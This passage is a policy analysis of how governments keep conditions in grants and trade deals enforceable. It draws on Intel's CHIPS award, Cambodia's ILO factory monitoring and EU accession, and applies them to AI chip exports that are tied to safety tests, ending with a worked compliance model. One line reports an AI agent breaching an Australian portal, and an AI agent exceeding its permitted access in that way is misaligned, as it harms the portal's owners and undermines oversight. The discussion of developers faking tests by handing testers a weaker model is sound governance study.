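The United States withdrew a much smaller benefit from Bangladesh. The Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. That June, Washington announced it would suspend Bangladesh's tariff preferences because of the country's labour record. But the preferences excluded most clothing and covered less than 1 per cent of Bangladesh's exports to the United States.

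Bangladesh soon amended its labour law, and many factories became safer. However, European clothing brands had already signed a binding agreement with unions to inspect their suppliers, and this probably affected the factories more than the American decision did. The EU kept its own preferences for Bangladesh, which gave clothing duty-free entry and were worth far more. The United States had not restored its preferences when the whole programme expired at the end of 2020.

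In these cases, governments withdrew benefits only when doing so cost their own economies little. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but before signing, a grantor should work out what it would lose by enforcing the terms and prepare a penalty it could afford to use.

### From grants to shares at Intel

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows how a grantor can change a condition even without a public finding of breach. Congress provided $39 billion in incentives to build chip factories. Companies could not use the money to buy back shares, and had to accept ten-year limits on expanding chip production in China. Recipients of large awards also had to plan childcare for workers and agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

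In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, to be paid as the company reached milestones in building and running its factories. Intel had received $2.2 billion by the end of January 2025, so the department still had most of the award as leverage.

The Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators in June 2025 that some awards had been too generous and that the department was renegotiating them. In August the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in exchange for the $5.7 billion still unpaid from the company's award and $3.2 billion from a separate defence programme. It paid $20.47 a share, which was below the market price.

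Intel received the $5.7 billion within days, earlier than planned. In return for the shares, the government removed the project milestones and waived its rights to recover the earlier grant and to share in Intel's profits. It kept the limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries. It also received the right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its manufacturing business.

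There was a reasonable case for the change. Intel was short of money and had already delayed its Ohio factories, so withholding payments might have delayed them further. Taxpayers also got shares in return for what would have been a grant. But the government could no longer withhold $5.7 billion if Intel failed to build the promised factories, and the shares gave it no equivalent leverage. As a large shareholder, it would also lose money if a penalty reduced Intel's share price.

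A government that took shares in an AI developer would face a similar conflict. If a safety test found a serious problem just before a profitable release, enforcing a delay would reduce the value of the government's own investment. A government that wants both shares and safety terms should let an agency that does not manage the investment decide on enforcement.

### Adapting a condition or selling it

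Some changes to a contract are necessary to preserve its original purpose when circumstances change. For example, the parties may need to replace a testing institute that has closed or lower a computing threshold as algorithms improve.

A grantor sells a condition when it drops the condition in exchange for something unrelated. For example, it might excuse a safety test in return for a larger data centre. The United States did something similar when it agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chips for a share of the revenue. The Intel deal was also partly a sale, since owning shares does not ensure that a factory gets built. However, the deal kept the limits on expansion abroad, which still served their original purpose.

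Deals often combine the two. South Korea adapted to a real increase in costs and still got its satellite, but it also waived a penalty and may have paid the seller extra. In Portugal, the refurbishment of a hotel in Albufeira, estimated at €150 million, was meant to compensate for the purchase of two German submarines. A hotel may create jobs, but it does not help a country maintain submarines. When the refurbishment stalled, the government and Ferrostaal were negotiating yet another arrangement, according to Portugal Resident's *Submarine ‘swop’ deal falls through*.

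An official can judge a revised deal by setting aside every new payment and investment and asking whether the remaining terms still protect against the original risk. They do if a developer that cannot use one institute agrees to equivalent tests at another, but not if it offers $100 million to cancel the tests, because no protection is left once the payment is set aside. The official should also ask whether the party bound by the deal caused the change in circumstances. A developer that waits until a week before release to book its test should not be able to renegotiate on the grounds that the institute is full.

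### Tools for making penalties usable

A performance bond is money or a bank guarantee that the obligor provides upfront and forfeits if it breaks the terms. The grantor can draw on the bond without first winning a lawsuit, which makes collection easier. Companies seem to take bonds seriously. Goodman quotes an arms industry executive who said in 2008 that offset obligations did not appear on company balance sheets but bonds and penalty clauses would. The executive said some firms had refused them for this reason.

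However, a bond does not make a vague promise enforceable. South Korea claimed a $43 million bond from BAE Systems after a plan for the company to upgrade the country's F-16 fighters collapsed, and BAE contested the claim in the American courts, according to AIN's *Korea Awaits New F-16 Upgrade Offer* (2015). The deal was not an offset, but the dispute concerned a "best efforts" promise of the kind some offset agreements contain. BAE had promised its best efforts to negotiate a good price with the US government, according to a note by the law firm Covington (2018). An American appeals court upheld a ruling that BAE had not broken its agreement, but refused to stop South Korea from suing in Korean courts, according to FindLaw's *BAE Systems Technology Solution and Services, Inc. v. Republic of Korea's Defense* (2018). A contract should therefore name the event that forfeits the bond and the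 court or arbitrator that will settle disputes.

The bond also has to be large enough to deter a breach. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might willingly forfeit a $50 million bond to release a model a week early. A bond that would deter that company could exclude a small one, which suggests setting the amount according to revenue or the size of the chip order. Bonds cost money to provide, and an obligor with bargaining power will try to pass the cost back to the grantor.

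A contract could automatically suspend the next chip shipment unless the grantor certified that the obligor had completed its tests. Officials would not have to announce a breach to stop the chips, which would make it easier to act against a powerful company. But a lost document or a slow inspector could also halt an honest operator's business. A short grace period would help, provided that it did not let anyone use an untested model.

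Waivers can also make an automatic rule meaningless. China would have lost its normal tariff rates without an annual presidential waiver, but presidents granted one every year from 1980 until China gained permanent status after joining the WTO. A better rule would limit the number and length of waivers and require a safety official to sign each one.

Graduated penalties start small and increase if the breach continues, so a grantor does not have to choose between ignoring a late report and ending the whole deal. According to Yang, South Korea's offset rules raise the unfulfilled value by 20 per cent for the first one-year extension and by 10 per cent for each further year. An obligation of $100 million would grow to $120 million after one year and about $130 million after two. But these increases may not deter a seller that never expects to fulfil the obligation.

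Safety tests can't be totalled like offset dollars, so safety terms need a different scale of penalties. A first late incident report could bring a fine, and a second could delay the next shipment. Releasing a model without its required test should lead immediately to suspension, since a developer could otherwise make one dangerous release and accept a mild first penalty.

Publishing amendments lets legislators, rival companies and the public see when a government gives up a condition. South Koreans had to learn about the revised satellite agreement largely from press reports and a lawsuit. Governments should publish each amendment before it takes effect and state what each side gives up. Some details, such as how a company protects its model weights, would have to stay confidential. Publicity also does not guarantee a good decision. The terms of the Intel deal were public within days, and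 Clinton openly explained his decision on China.

Scheduled reviews let the parties update test methods and thresholds without having to improvise during a dispute, but they also give the obligor regular opportunities to ask for weaker terms. China's annual renewal became a lobbying contest in which businesses had much to lose from enforcement. The contract should therefore limit what a review can change. A technical body could replace an outdated test with one at least as demanding, but it could not accept investment, revenue or shares in place of a test. If the parties failed to agree on an update, the old terms would stay in force, so neither side could weaken them by refusing to decide.

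## Keeping the terms alive when leverage fades

A threat to stop the next shipment means little to an obligor that already has everything it wanted. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and economists call it the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, the host government needs its money and skills, so the company can ask for low taxes and light rules. The company cannot move the mine once it is dug, so the government can then raise taxes or add conditions. The company will usually stay as long as it earns more than it would by leaving.

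History fits the theory only partly. Governments took over more and more foreign companies until the mid-1970s, but almost all of them stopped within about five years, and very few did it in the 1980s. One likely reason is that they did not want to frighten away further investment. Bargaining power shifts less after delivery when both sides expect to deal again.

In a chip deal the exporter, like the mining company, delivers something it cannot easily recover. Arms buyers face the same problem when the equipment contract ends before the offset does, and India's auditors found that suppliers could then gain by defaulting. Power can also shift towards the exporting country, because an operator that has built a data centre around that country's chips is exposed to new demands from it. Operators may therefore ask for a discount or a legal guarantee before they build.

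### Cambodia's extra quotas

A trade agreement between the United States and Cambodia is a good test of what happens when leverage disappears, because the benefit ended on a known date and inspectors kept visiting the factories afterwards.

Rich countries used to limit clothing imports from most producers with quotas. Cambodia entered the trade too late to have any, so investors from elsewhere in Asia built factories there, and its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. The American textile industry asked for limits, while American labour groups complained about conditions in the factories. The agreement that began in January 1999 set quotas on the 12 largest categories of Cambodian clothing, but allowed the United States to raise them each year if the factories substantially complied with labour law.

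According to Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, the two governments met twice a year to set practical targets, which the United States used to decide on the next bonus. Cambodia's own inspectors were not credible, since civil servants earned about $28 a month and bribery was common. The governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, which had never inspected private workplaces before. It hired eight Cambodian monitors at salaries that made bribes less tempting.

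In the original design, factories could choose whether to accept inspection, but the bonus went to the whole country, so a factory could stay out and still benefit from improvements that others paid for. The Cambodian government fixed this by giving export quota only to factories that took part. The ILO then decided to publish the names of factories that had not corrected their violations by a second visit.

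The bonus was 9 per cent in each year from 2000 to 2002, 12 per cent in 2003 and 18 per cent in 2004. Inspections began only in 2001, so the United States granted at least the first bonus before any inspection. Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million in exports. Monitoring had a budget of $1.4 million for its first three years, so the 2002 bonus was worth about 120 times the average annual budget, although the bonus figure measures export sales, not profit.

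Results were respectable but uneven. Of 121 factories that the ILO inspected twice, 61 per cent made between a third and two-thirds of the suggested corrections, 8 per cent made more, and the rest made less than a third. Polaski, formerly the US State Department's senior official for labour affairs, also notes that exports of clothing outside the quotas quadrupled between 1999 and 2002, and takes this as a sign that buyers were choosing Cambodia for its labour standards. That may be partly right, but a quota also gives factories a reason to switch to products it does not cover.

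### Compliance after the quotas ended

The quota system expired at the end of 2004, and the American bonus ended with it. Cambodia kept the inspections and still required every exporting factory to take part. Its government and manufacturers had asked the ILO in 2003 to stay, and both contributed money. Oka explains in *Channels of buyer influence* that the government saw monitoring as a way to attract buyers who worried about their reputations, and that those buyers valued the ILO's approval. Inspection also saved the buyers money. The number that had stopped doing their own audits grew from 6 in 2006 to 31 in 2010, according to Stanford Law School and Worker Rights Consortium's *Monitoring in the Dark* (2013).

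In November 2006 the programme stopped naming factories. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, by Ang, Brown and colleagues, uses this change to study the effect of publicity. The data cover 1,154 inspections of 363 factories between 2001 and 2008, with about 405 questions per inspection. Average compliance rose from 84 per cent at the first inspection to 91 per cent at the fifth, so factories did not simply return to their old habits once the bonus ended.

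Improvement slowed after naming stopped. In the study's broadest estimate, factories were 25 percentage points more likely to meet a requirement for the first time while the programme was naming offenders. That figure includes first inspections, when a factory could count as newly compliant for something it had always done. For the year around the change, the coefficients imply a difference of about 20 points at second visits and show no clear gain at third visits.

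Compliance was also about 4 points higher in factories whose main buyer published social responsibility reports than in the rest. In factories without such a buyer, compliance fell after naming ended but stayed above its starting level. Some of the difference may reflect careful buyers choosing better factories.

*Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?* (Brown, Dehejia and Robertson, 2013) followed 446 factories until 2011 and examined backsliding, where a factory corrected a problem and then let it return. Its estimates imply that while the programme named factories, the rate of backsliding was about a tenth of what it was later. The direction of this effect agrees with the earlier study, but its size is doubtful because a factory needed at least three inspections before it could backslide in this sense, and Ang and colleagues' data contain only 48 third visits by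 the end of 2006.

Factories were more likely to backslide when wages rose, probably because this left less money for everything else, but having a reputation-conscious buyer did not predict backsliding. Brown and colleagues also found that factories which improved after their first inspection were more likely to stay in business, and argue that managers had learned that some better practices paid for themselves. The study could not fully rule out another explanation, that good managers both treat workers better and keep factories open.

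When the programme began naming factories again in 2014, it published every factory's record on 21 critical issues, such as unlocked emergency exits and correct minimum wages, but not on most others. This allowed a better comparison than before. Robertson (2019), in *Lights On*, found that compliance on the critical issues rose by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points relative to the rest. The programme also listed the factories with the worst overall records, and these fell a further 3.6 points behind the others. Many of them were small and may have lacked the money to improve.

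Average compliance across all questions nevertheless fell from 92 per cent in 2014 to 89 per cent in 2017. Changes in which factories were open could explain some of the fall. Managers also seem to have shifted their effort towards whatever the public could see.

Workers' lives did not improve as much as the scores. The Stanford and Worker Rights Consortium researchers report that real wages fell over the programme's first decade or so, and that employers moved almost all their workers onto repeated temporary contracts, which made it easier to punish union members. They add that smaller subcontractors, where violations were more common, were not inspected. The Consortium campaigns for workers' rights, but its criticism is compatible with the compliance data, because a factory could pay the legal minimum every month while inflation reduced what it would buy.

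### What lasted after joining the European Union

Membership of the European Union (EU) is a harder case, because a country receives most of the benefit at once and the EU has no procedure for expelling members. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that such countries had adopted EU rules mainly because they believed both the promise of membership and the threat of exclusion. The researchers doubted that progress would continue after the countries joined, partly because governments had often adopted the rules only superficially.

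The first results were better than that. Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) compared records of breaches of EU law and found that, in the first four years after the new members joined, virtually all of them did better than virtually all the old ones. Sedelmeier suggests, as explanations for others to test, that the newcomers were more sensitive to public criticism and that they had built efficient machinery for passing EU laws while they were candidates.

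Political reforms also held up at first. In *Why No Backsliding?*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches combined governance statistics with expert interviews and opinion surveys. They found that reform slowed after accession but saw no general reversal. They argue that the new members' greater dependence on EU aid and trade made up for some of the EU's lost leverage. Their *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* reached a similar conclusion about Bulgaria and Romania, which the EU continued to monitor after they joined.

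These studies appeared before the worst reversals. From 2010 in Hungary and 2015 in Poland, new governments weakened the independence of the courts and put pressure on the media. Both countries had been EU members for years by then, so the reversals took both the loss of the accession incentive and a government that wanted to undo the reforms.

The type of condition mattered. Most EU laws state what a country must do and by when, and the Commission can sue a government that doesn't comply. But the EU applied democratic standards to candidates without exact benchmarks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A country could therefore have an excellent record on product safety while its government replaced the judges.

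Domestic opposition also mattered. A comparison of five new EU members found that gender equality bodies could survive an unsympathetic government if other institutions had the power to block their abolition. Hungary's governing party faced few such obstacles after 2010, because its two-thirds majority let it rewrite the constitution. The EU still had money to withhold, and in December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, but by then the government had had 12 years to entrench its changes.

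### Tariff cuts for investment pledges

A government can also lose leverage when a court removes the power behind it. In 2025 the United States agreed to lower tariffs for several trading partners that promised to invest there. Japan pledged $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion, and each got a general rate of 15 per cent. Many of the tariffs Washington had threatened them with rested on a 1977 law about economic emergencies. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise tariffs.

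The ruling did not affect tariffs imposed under a separate national-security law, including those on cars. Japan and South Korea export many cars to the United States and had negotiated a lower rate on them, so they still had a reason to keep their pledges. A country that mainly exported other goods would have had much less to lose. A grantor that offers tariff relief in return for safety practices should therefore check whether the original tariff would survive a lawsuit.

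Another weakness is that commitments can outlast the governments that negotiated them. South Korea capped its cash contributions at $20 billion a year, so paying the $200 billion cash part of its pledge would take at least ten years. Most of that money would fall due after the president who negotiated the deal had left office. A ten-year promise to test AI models would likewise depend on governments that had not yet been elected.

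### How chip leverage erodes

Once an operator has installed its chips, a threat to withhold more chips affects only its future purchases. Two other changes can make those purchases less important.

One reason leverage could fade is rival supply. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that countries shut out of the American market would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking. If Washington alienated Japan and the Netherlands, they could also speed up Chinese chipmaking by relaxing their controls on the equipment it needs. In June 2025 the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Output has probably grown since. American leverage in negotiations with Malaysia or Brazil depends on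 how many of those chips China is willing to export and whether they are good enough for the buyer's purpose.

The other change is in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips 29 days of training would need about 1,700 chips for the same period a year later, roughly the amount that the AI Diffusion Rule let a firm import each year without a licence. After two years it would need fewer than 300, which is below even the tighter limit that the Carnegie Endowment proposed. This assumes that the developer can copy or reproduce the better methods, which not every developer could do.

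Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

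The two statements are compatible because better algorithms make it cheaper to reach a fixed level of ability, but a company that wants to lead has to keep up with rivals who have the same algorithms and more chips. A grantor therefore loses leverage much faster over a developer that only wants last year's abilities than over one that wants to lead. This is a problem for safety because last year's abilities may already be dangerous.

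Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls it outdated to see chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that success increasingly depends on how widely a country uses AI, and that smaller models can be valuable for particular jobs. But wide use also requires many chips, even if they need not be the best. The paper also cites a Huawei phone that appeared in 2023 despite American controls, though a phone is weak evidence of whether China can supply large data centres. The argument is strongest for customers that run modest models and weakest for those training the largest.

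### How chip leverage renews

Unlike a mine, which may produce for decades, a leading AI chip soon falls behind newer ones. Suppose an operator receives the same number of chips in each of three years, and each year's chips are twice as powerful as the previous year's. Before the final shipment, the operator has two-thirds of the chips but only 43 per cent of the computing power it expects from the deal. The exporter can still withhold the other 57 per cent.

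Doubling is an optimistic assumption, though the Carnegie Endowment used it when proposing to raise its licence-free limit each year as chips improve. If each generation were only 25 per cent more powerful, the last shipment would make up 41 per cent of the total. Either way, the exporter loses this advantage if it delivers early or promises the next generation without conditions.

Servicing can also renew leverage, but it works better for some products than others. Installed AI chips can keep running for a long time without the maker's latest software. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so their suppliers keep more influence after a sale. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of these machines, so Washington needs their governments' help to use that influence.

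Renting out computing power avoids much of the problem, because the customer never owns the chips. If a developer skips a required test, a cloud company can suspend its account the same day, whereas nobody can easily collect 10,000 processors from a warehouse abroad. Chatham House recommends combining limits on training with checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud and on what scale. However, a foreign government may refuse to run essential services on rented computing power if another government can order the provider to cut them off.

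### When the grantor changes its mind

A condition can end while the leverage behind it is intact, if a new government wants something different. Washington still controlled scarce chips when the new administration repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and still owned the land when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141.

Such reversals can also weaken the next offer. Chatham House argues that American unpredictability gives friendly countries a reason to build AI infrastructure that the United States does not control. A country that has done so will need fewer American chips when a later administration asks for safety tests.

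Cambodia's agreement survived a change of US administration. The Clinton administration negotiated it, and the Bush administration continued it and granted the largest bonus. The agreement was modest, with a fixed term and a benefit that Cambodia had to earn each year, and American labour groups had asked for action on Cambodian factories before it existed. A safety condition with support from only one party or one ministry would be easier to drop.

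### What helped terms last

No study has compared these methods directly, so the ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports each one.

| What may keep terms alive | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publicity | Cambodian factories, before and after naming stopped and resumed | Moderate to strong |
| Repeated benefits | Cambodia's yearly bonus; EU aid after accession | Moderate |
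| Local beneficiaries | Cambodian exporters and their foreign buyers | Moderate |
| Domestic law | Cambodia's inspection rule; EU law in the new member states | Mixed |
| Technical lock-in | Costly improvements in Cambodian factories | Weak |

Publicity rates highest because Robertson could compare published and unpublished issues in the same factories. A chip exporter could publish whether each data centre had met a few essential terms, such as completing every required test. This would work best where customers cared about the results. A bank or hospital that refused to use an operator with a missing test would put pressure on it to comply, as reputation-conscious clothing brands did with factories in Cambodia. The exporter should choose the published items carefully, since operators may neglect the unpublished ones.

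Repeated benefits give the obligor a reason to keep complying each year. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for publicity, because there was no similar country without a bonus to compare with Cambodia. The case also shows that a benefit can continue after the grantor stops providing it if someone else takes over, as the clothing buyers did with their orders.

Those buyers and their suppliers were also the programme's local defenders. AI safety has fewer natural defenders, but a grantor could create some by helping the host country set up a testing institute that had its own staff and budget and also served local companies. The institute would have a reason to resist if a later government wanted to end the tests, though it might also defend tests that were no longer useful.

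A domestic law can keep a practice going after the foreign benefit ends, but Hungary shows that a law gives a reform little protection when one party controls the legislature. The law needs someone with the power to enforce it against the government's wishes. A grantor might ask the host country to let an independent regulator order tests, and to let the courts hear complaints when the regulator fails to order them.

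Technical lock-in relies on measures that are hard to undo, but Ang and colleagues found that Cambodian factories were 7.5 percentage points less likely to make a first-time improvement if it required a large, irreversible investment. A grantor may therefore have to pay for such measures at the start, when its leverage is greatest. Safeguards built into a chip last only as long as the operator uses that chip, so the parties would have to agree on them again for each new generation of chips.

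## A worked example: a four-year chip deal

An official can use simple arithmetic to estimate when an obligor will stop complying. Suppose a government lets a foreign company import 100,000 AI chips, on condition that the company has every large model it trains tested before release. The deal is fictional and its numbers are illustrative:

- The chips arrive in four equal tranches, one at the start of each year. The condition applies until the end of the fourth year.
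- Each chip is worth $10,000 more to the buyer than its price, so a tranche of 25,000 chips has a net value of $250 million.
- Real compliance costs the buyer $40 million a year more than a convincing show of it, such as giving the testers a weaker model than the one it plans to release.

An honest buyer gains $1 billion from the chips and spends an extra $160 million over four years, so it has good reason to sign.

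### The rule

A buyer that cares only about money complies if

C ≤ d × w × (L + B)

where:

- C is the extra cost of real compliance for the year
- d is the chance that the grantor detects a breach
- w is the chance that the grantor acts on a breach it has detected
- L is the net value of the undelivered tranches, which is the grantor's leverage
- B is the value of any bond the buyer would forfeit.

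*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a similar rule with a single probability. Here d and w are separate because a government can discover a breach and do nothing.

The rule assumes no discounting, so a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today. It also assumes that the buyer is indifferent to risk and considers one year's compliance at a time. Finally, it assumes that the grantor never punishes a buyer that complied, and that if the grantor does act, it does so before the next delivery, cancels every remaining tranche and keeps the whole bond.

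### When the buyer stops complying

Let d be 0.4 and w be 0.5. Both are guesses, though two cases lend them some support. OpenAI took weeks to record its own agent's breach of an Australian portal, and South Korea waived a penalty that Lockheed Martin owed. The product of d and w is 0.2, so a buyer that cheats has a one-in-five chance each year of losing its remaining chips.

The table gives the buyer's expected loss from cheating when there is no bond. It also covers cases where the grantor acts on only one in five detected breaches, and where a rival supplier's chips would replace half the value of the cancelled ones.

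| After delivery | Undelivered value (L) | Expected loss, w = 0.5 | Expected loss, w = 0.2 | Expected loss with a rival supplier, w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $750 million | $150 million | $60 million | $75 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $100 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $250 million | $50 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When w is 0.5 and there is no rival, the buyer complies until the last tranche arrives. It then saves $40 million by pretending to comply. A bond of at least $200 million would prevent this, because a one-in-five chance of losing $200 million costs the buyer $40 million on average.

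When w is 0.2, compliance fails after the third delivery. It is already precarious after the second, when the expected loss from cheating exactly equals the $40 million cost of complying. A buyer that planned further ahead would stop complying then. It would expect to cheat the following year, with an 8 per cent chance of losing the last tranche, so the two undelivered tranches would be worth $480 million to it instead of $500 million. Its expected loss would be 8 per cent of $480 million, or $38.4 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

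Compliance also ends after the third delivery if there is a rival supplier, if the exporter has overestimated d by a factor of two, or if real compliance costs $80 million instead of $40 million.

If the exporter delivers all 100,000 chips on the first day, L is zero from the start, so without a bond the buyer never has a financial reason to comply. The next table gives the smallest bond that would keep the buyer complying in each year.

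| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original deal, w = 0.5 | None | None | None | $200 million |
| Weak enforcement, w = 0.2 | None | None | $250 million | $500 million |
| Rival supplier, w = 0.5 | None | None | $75 million | $200 million |
| Rival supplier and weak enforcement | $125 million | $250 million | $375 million | $500 million |
| All chips delivered at once, w = 0.5 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

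A bond of $500 million may be too expensive for many buyers. An exporter could reduce it by making suspension and forfeiture automatic. If that raised w from 0.2 to 0.8, a bond of $125 million would be enough in the fourth year, and the buyer would need none before then. The exporter could also hold back half the chips for the last delivery. That would keep the buyer complying through the third year even if w stayed at 0.2, but the exporter would still need a bond for the fourth.

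### What real chips are worth

A chip's price is easier to find than its value to a particular buyer. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a consultancy's guide updated in October 2026, puts an Nvidia H100 at $25,000 to $40,000 and a newer B200 at $30,000 to $50,000. Morgan Stanley estimates about $55,000 for each chip in Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. At B200 prices, the fictional buyer would pay $3 billion to $5 billion for its 100,000 chips.

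The net value of $10,000 a chip is probably too low. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) calculates that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one. After one year the owner would be ahead by $26,000 to $75,000 a chip, if customers rented the rack all year at the quoted price. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), an investor's newsletter, estimates that an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023 will earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, a net gain of $61,000 before borrowing costs.

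Prices in China give some idea of what buyers will pay to get around export controls. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that a server with eight B300 chips cost about $1 million there in April, compared with $550,000 in the United States, a difference of about $56,000 a chip. The Financial Times found a larger gap, of about $87,500 a chip, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. These are black-market prices in a shortage, and a buyer of 100,000 chips would probably pay less for each.

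In the fictional deal, a chip must have a net value of at least $8,000 to keep the buyer complying in the third year, or $20,000 if w is 0.2. At $50,000 a chip, the expected loss in the third year would be $100 million even with weak enforcement. But the loss would still be zero in the fourth year, so more valuable chips do not remove the need for a bond.

The exporter can only estimate L, because it depends on what the chips earn inside the buyer's company, minus what the buyer could earn with its next-best option. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes these internal earnings, which outsiders cannot see, from what another buyer would pay for the chips. L can also fall during the deal. Zeoli reports that H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 but only $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025, before rents rose by 38 per cent in five months. If rents fell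 as sharply after the second delivery, the buyer could stop complying a year early.

### How long the chips last

Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how long recent chip designs were used to train the largest models. The median was 3.9 years from a chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. A buyer that wants to stay at the frontier will therefore need to replace its first tranche about when the deal ends. If it expects to buy another $250 million tranche, and would lose it for cheating, its expected loss from cheating in the fourth year is $50 million and the deal needs no bond.

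A buyer that mostly runs existing models can wait much longer. Zeoli notes that Google kept one type of Nvidia chip in its cloud for nine years after launch. If the testing condition lasts as long as the chips do, the bond may have to stay in place for years after the final delivery.

The exporter could not rely on repossessing the chips instead, even if it had the power to. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had lost 84 per cent of its value by March 2026, when it sold for $1,900.

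### What compliance costs

$40 million a year may be too high for testing and paperwork alone. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, or $0.7 million to $13.4 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The estimate is three years old, and its publisher was arguing for stricter rules. If C were $10 million, the buyer would comply for the first three years even when w is 0.2. A $50 million bond would be enough to make the buyer comply in the fourth year when w is 0.5.

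Delay could cost far more than the tests. Suppose the buyer must hold back a new model for 30 working days, or about six weeks, and the model would have earned $5 million a day. The wait would cost $210 million, more than the expected loss of $150 million from cheating in the first year, so the buyer would cheat from the start. A developer could reduce this cost by preparing for release during the tests.

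Audit fees are not part of C if the buyer pays them whether it complies or only pretends to. A deeper audit can help by raising d and by making pretending more expensive, which reduces C. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. A grantor could require a higher level where it expects to act on few of the breaches it finds. But outside reviewers can create security risks, as *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges.

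### What the rule leaves out

Honest errors by inspectors make compliance less attractive. Suppose an inspector wrongly finds a breach 10 per cent of the time when the buyer has complied. Complying then reduces the chance of an adverse finding from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, instead of to zero. In the third year, the expected loss the buyer avoids by complying falls from $50 million to $37.5 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

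Concern for its reputation can lead a buyer to comply without any action by the grantor. If exposure of a breach would cost the buyer $100 million in lost customers, and the chance of exposure is 40 per cent, the expected loss is $40 million. That would be just enough to keep the buyer compliant in the fourth year without a bond.

The buyer may also want safer models for its own reasons. If testing saves it $40 million a year in recalls and lawsuits, C is zero and no threat is necessary. The grantor may then be paying for tests that the buyer would have run anyway. Rival states, however, may have a reason to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two powers that can each secretly violate an AI agreement to gain an advantage over the other. When the obligor is a state, C should include the value of that advantage, which could be far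 greater than the cost of testing.

Political change can also weaken the incentive. If the buyer thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that a new government will cancel the last tranche whatever the buyer does, its expected loss from cheating in the third year falls below $40 million. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Gulf governments similarly feared in November that turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just left, would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports.

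A grantor can also give up its leverage voluntarily. In November 2025 the United States let G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In July 2026 Washington let G42 and other approved companies in the Emirates import such chips without a licence. The official reasons included the Emirates' help against Iran and investment in America, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Washington could restore the licence requirement, but until it does, it has no routine opportunity to withhold G42's next shipment.

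Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Hancock reports that Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. If Humain needs American approval for the remaining 565,000, and each is worth $10,000 net, even a 1 per cent chance of losing them has an expected cost of $56.5 million. Washington therefore appears to have far more leverage over Humain than over G42, although both began with the same allowance.

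### A checklist for a real deal

1. What would the obligor have to do for safety that it would not do anyway? If nothing, the deal has no safety value to protect.
2. How much of the benefit can the grantor still withhold? Count deliveries, not approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records list those chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they still provide leverage if the government can revoke the licences.
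3. What could the obligor get elsewhere? Subtract the value of a rival's chips, and check again whenever a competitor releases a better one.
4. How much would the obligor save by pretending to comply? Include the revenue it would lose by delaying a release.
5. Who would detect a breach, and would they do so before the next delivery?
6. Who decides whether to act, and what would acting cost them? If the same minister announced the deal, use a low value for w.
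7. On what date does the last safety obligation end? A bond or a further delivery must still be at stake on that date.
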